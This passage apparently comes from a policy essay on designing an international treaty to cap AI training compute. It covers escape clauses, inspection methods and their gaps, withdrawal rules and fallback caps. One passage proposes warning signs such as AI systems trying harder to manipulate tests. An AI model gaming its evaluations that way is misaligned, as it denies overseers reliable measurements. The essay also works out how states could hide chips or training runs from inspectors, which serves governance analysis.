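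Arms control treaties usually lack an escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner suggest this is because leaders face fewer domestic surprises over weapons than over trade. By that reasoning, an AI agreement would need an escape clause, because companies, investors and armed forces would all press for exceptions. But their model also assumes that a country that raises tariffs for one period starts the next on the same footing as before, whereas a country that builds weapons or AI models for a year still has them afterwards.

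### A six-month suspension

A long wartime suspension was tolerable under the gold standard because returning to the old gold price repaid lenders and left no country with a lasting advantage.

Suppose the United States and China have agreed on a cap of 10²⁴ operations, with a similar clause. China declares a security emergency, suspends its obligations for six months, and promises to return to the cap. With 25,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, it could carry out about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, or 160 times the cap.

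Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. In Gan's example, a follower needs less than six months to catch up once a pause has lasted two years, so the leader could stay ahead if the follower suspended its obligations early in the pause, but might lose its lead if the same suspension came later. If the United States suspended its obligations instead, its lead could grow to about 13 months. Either outcome could end the agreement if governments believe that a lead of six months or a year is decisive.

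The United States would probably suspend its obligations too rather than wait to find out, because under Gan's payoffs, a country whose rival advances gets 0.6 if it waits and 1.0 if it races. The agreement would then end because of a clause meant to preserve it.

In theory, charging a country for using the suspension clause might deter it from doing so without good reason. In Gan's invented figures, China would gain 0.7 from a suspension that the United States tolerated, so a charge of 0.8 would remove the incentive. If the United States received the 0.8, it would have 1.4 and do better by waiting than by racing. But if China were about to overtake the United States, nobody could make it pay. China would have to hand over collateral beforehand, such as chips held in a third country. Even then, money or chips might not adequately compensate the United States for losing the lead.

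A narrower clause would limit the damage directly. It should specify a number of operations instead of months, since 25,000 chips could perform 26 times the capped number of operations in 30 days. For example, a member might be allowed one run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which those chips could finish in under two and a half days. Inspectors would supervise the run, and the other members could do a run of the same size, which would remove most of the advantage of going first. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft has a related provision that would let the council authorise particular runs above the cap by a two-thirds vote, for instance for medical technology.

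In a war or an epidemic, a government might need only to run existing models more. The clause could allow this without allowing new training, if inspectors checked that the models were not doing banned AI research. Postponing inspections is more dangerous, because six months without them gives a member as much time to train in secret as a six-month suspension. A delay of a few days, with sensors still recording the chips' power use and network traffic, would be easier to accept.

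### Why openness can be dangerous

The Gold Pool's members could watch the London gold price, but members of an AI agreement would need inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this need is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government attack the inspected country.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. If we ignore the difference between present and future payoffs, the first state will keep its promise without inspections when

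(p + d × (1 – p)) × reward for complying ≥ p × gain from new weapons – cost of trying.

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. Suppose that p is 10%, the reward is 20, the gain is 100 and the cost is 2. Then d must be at least one in three. If spies and satellites are that likely to detect an effort, the two states need no inspectors. Otherwise, the first state must open its territory to them, and the deal will fail if an attack then becomes worth more to the other state than peace.

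Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad arms limits without inspections. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

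The three cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, so the pattern matters even if it does not hold everywhere. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of a later book by Vaynman, describes how uncertainty from a new leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

An inspection of a data centre could reveal military projects, allow someone to steal a model, or show a saboteur where to strike. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty makes this problem worse by requiring members to register the location of every large group of chips with the agency. Because the treaty would also let members destroy the hardware of a country that broke the rules, a government might reasonably see the register as a list of targets.

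### What inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, review the available methods. The main ones work best in combination:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and tracking new ones from the factory | How many declared chips exist and where they are | Chips that someone hid before the count |
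| Visiting data centres and installing cameras | Whether chips have left a declared site | Undeclared sites, and what the chips are computing |
| Checking workloads | Whether the chips did what their owner recorded | A banned run spread over several sites, or hidden in unexplained chip time |
| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and many other kinds of cheating | Small projects that few people know about |

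Workload checks are the most complicated. A data centre would record every job, and inspectors would rerun some of them on computers that both sides trusted. They would then add up the chip time not accounted for in the records. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours, and 25,000 chips provide 18 million chip-hours in 30 days, so inspectors would have to account for over 96% of the chip time to rule out a banned run within one month. Even if only 1% were unaccounted for each month, the owner could reach the cap in about four months.

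A simpler measure is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but very slow links to the outside. Such a group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a large training run. Better methods for training over slow links would weaken this safeguard.

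Most of these methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart expect that physical access can often replace missing technology, but Coe and Vaynman's evidence suggests that states are most likely to refuse physical access. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe another difficulty in *Dual Use Deception*. When a technology has both civilian and military uses, states want to limit competition over weapons without giving up the civilian benefits. An AI agreement would therefore leave millions of chips running, so inspectors could not treat a working chip as a sign of cheating.

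Devices attached to the chips could reduce the need for visits by inspectors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors would also take apart about one finished device in a thousand. This would give them a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices, but by the same formula only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. A thief might need only one tampered device to steal a powerful model.

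Koopmanschap and Barten offer a three-part test of whether verification is complete. Every new chip must enter a monitored facility, inspectors must find all the chips that already exist, and no monitored chip may break the rules. They consider tracking new chips feasible because so few companies make them. Inspectors could shut down any monitored facility they could not check, but finding hidden chips is much harder.

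Using public records, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but have located the buildings for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that perhaps a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a fuller search. Small sites are hard to spot because the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. A government might be able to hide a site with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

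A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach a cap of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Under the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft, once the council had voted for an inspection, a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. The inspectors would probably find the chips, but the finished model could be elsewhere. Quick access therefore works better against long or repeated violations than against a single small run.

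An agreement could also pass the three-part test and still fail. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out chips sold to consumers, how two rivals would check each other's domestic enforcement, and what members should do after finding a violation.

### Binding the strongest members in public

The United States promised to sell gold at $35 an ounce but never promised to limit the inflation that made that price impossible to keep. An AI agreement would need to restrict the leading countries' own AI development directly, including their military projects, in ways others could see. The United States and China could admit the first inspectors, name the data centres they were placing under supervision, and cancel specific training runs before asking anything of other countries.

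The naval negotiations of 1921 and 1922 are a good model. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened them by offering to scrap 30 of his country's large warships. The resulting treaty listed the ships to be scrapped by name, so any government could check whether they were gone. Chips are harder to track than battleships, but members of an AI agreement could list them by serial number and watch them being destroyed or removed.

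Such promises would make a reversal obvious but would not prevent it. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although the treaty had no end date and had limited American missile defences for thirty years. Both countries had decided the limits no longer served them, and the other members could not make them stay.

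### Keeping one failure from spreading

The devaluation of the pound in 1967 started a run on gold. Private buyers drained official reserves until March 1968, when central banks separated the official market from the private one. An AI agreement could include barriers like this from the start, so that one failure would not spread. If a small country broke the cap, it would lose its supply of chips while everyone else remained bound. Governments could also put incident reporting, inspections and the cap in separate treaties, so that a dispute over the cap would not stop countries from reporting accidents.

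Ordinary treaties usually survive a departure. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or about 26 a year, as Couveinhes Matsumoto (2022) notes in *Présentation La dénonciation des traités*. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that one member's departure rarely means an organisation is about to collapse, though several departures can end it. Members sometimes return, as Indonesia did after leaving the United Nations in 1965.

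The political scientist Averell Schmidt finds that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. This might deter a country that wanted further cooperation from leaving an AI agreement, but it would matter less to one that expected AI to make it dominant.

Most of this evidence comes from treaties in which no single member was essential. The economist Scott Barrett showed in 1994 that much depends on how many countries an agreement needs. In a simple version of the argument with ten countries, each country that shows restraint loses 2.5 but provides a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten showed restraint, each would gain 7.5, but only a group of three is stable. Each of the three gains 0.5, and if one left, the other two would stop as well, because each would be giving up 2.5 for a benefit of 2. A fourth country has no reason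 to join, because it already gains 3 without showing restraint and would gain only 1.5 as a member.

An agreement on frontier AI is closer to the group of three than to the group of ten, because the United States and China could together stop most frontier development. Each would have a reason to stay, knowing that if it left, the other would no longer restrain itself. But if one of them left, no barrier could contain the damage.

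Barriers are more useful against outsiders. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in the restricted chemicals with countries that had not joined, and Barrett credits the ban with making membership attractive. Members of an AI agreement could similarly refuse to sell chips to outsiders, as long as members made nearly all the good chips.

### A fallback agreed before a crisis

When the United States stopped converting foreign governments' dollars into gold in 1971, governments had no agreed plan for what should follow. The new fixed rates they negotiated lasted 15 months. The wider bands that saved the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1993 worked better, but ministers had to devise them over a weekend.

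Members of an AI agreement could decide in advance what would replace a cap they could no longer keep. They might move from a cap of 10²⁴ operations to one of 10²⁵, with the same inspections, instead of to no limit. If the higher cap failed too, they could continue to report large training runs and accidents, and to share the safety research that would make a race less dangerous. Aarne and Petrie propose something similar for AI chips, which would have a baseline set of rules to fall back on.

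A crisis might also call for tighter limits. Wagman proposes that governments agree now on warning signs, such as AI systems doing much more AI research by themselves or trying harder to manipulate tests. When the signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. Governments would still have to agree that a sign had appeared, so the thresholds would need to be as precise as the formula for the cap.

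Few treaties include provisions for their own failure. Finke examined eight cases, from nuclear arms control to the Paris climate agreement, and found that none specified when the whole treaty should end. They mainly covered what happens if one member wants to leave. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, could be extended by no more than five years. Russia suspended its participation during the extension, and the treaty has since expired.

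A notice period can give members time to negotiate before a departure takes effect. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and left ten years later. For AI, Finke recommends four months' notice, which is how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. This would let members leave soon enough to stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up. Four months is fairly short compared with the notice periods in other agreements, at the 28th percentile of 86.

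The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires twelve months' notice from a departing country, which would have to surrender or disable all its large groups of chips in that time. This would protect the remaining members better, but a superpower that had decided to resume AI development would be unlikely to comply, and might not sign a treaty with such a rule.

A comfortable fallback also makes the original promise easier to abandon. Members could reduce that temptation by allowing the looser limits only when the United States and China both agreed to them. A country that walked out without that agreement would lose access to other members' chips and safety research.
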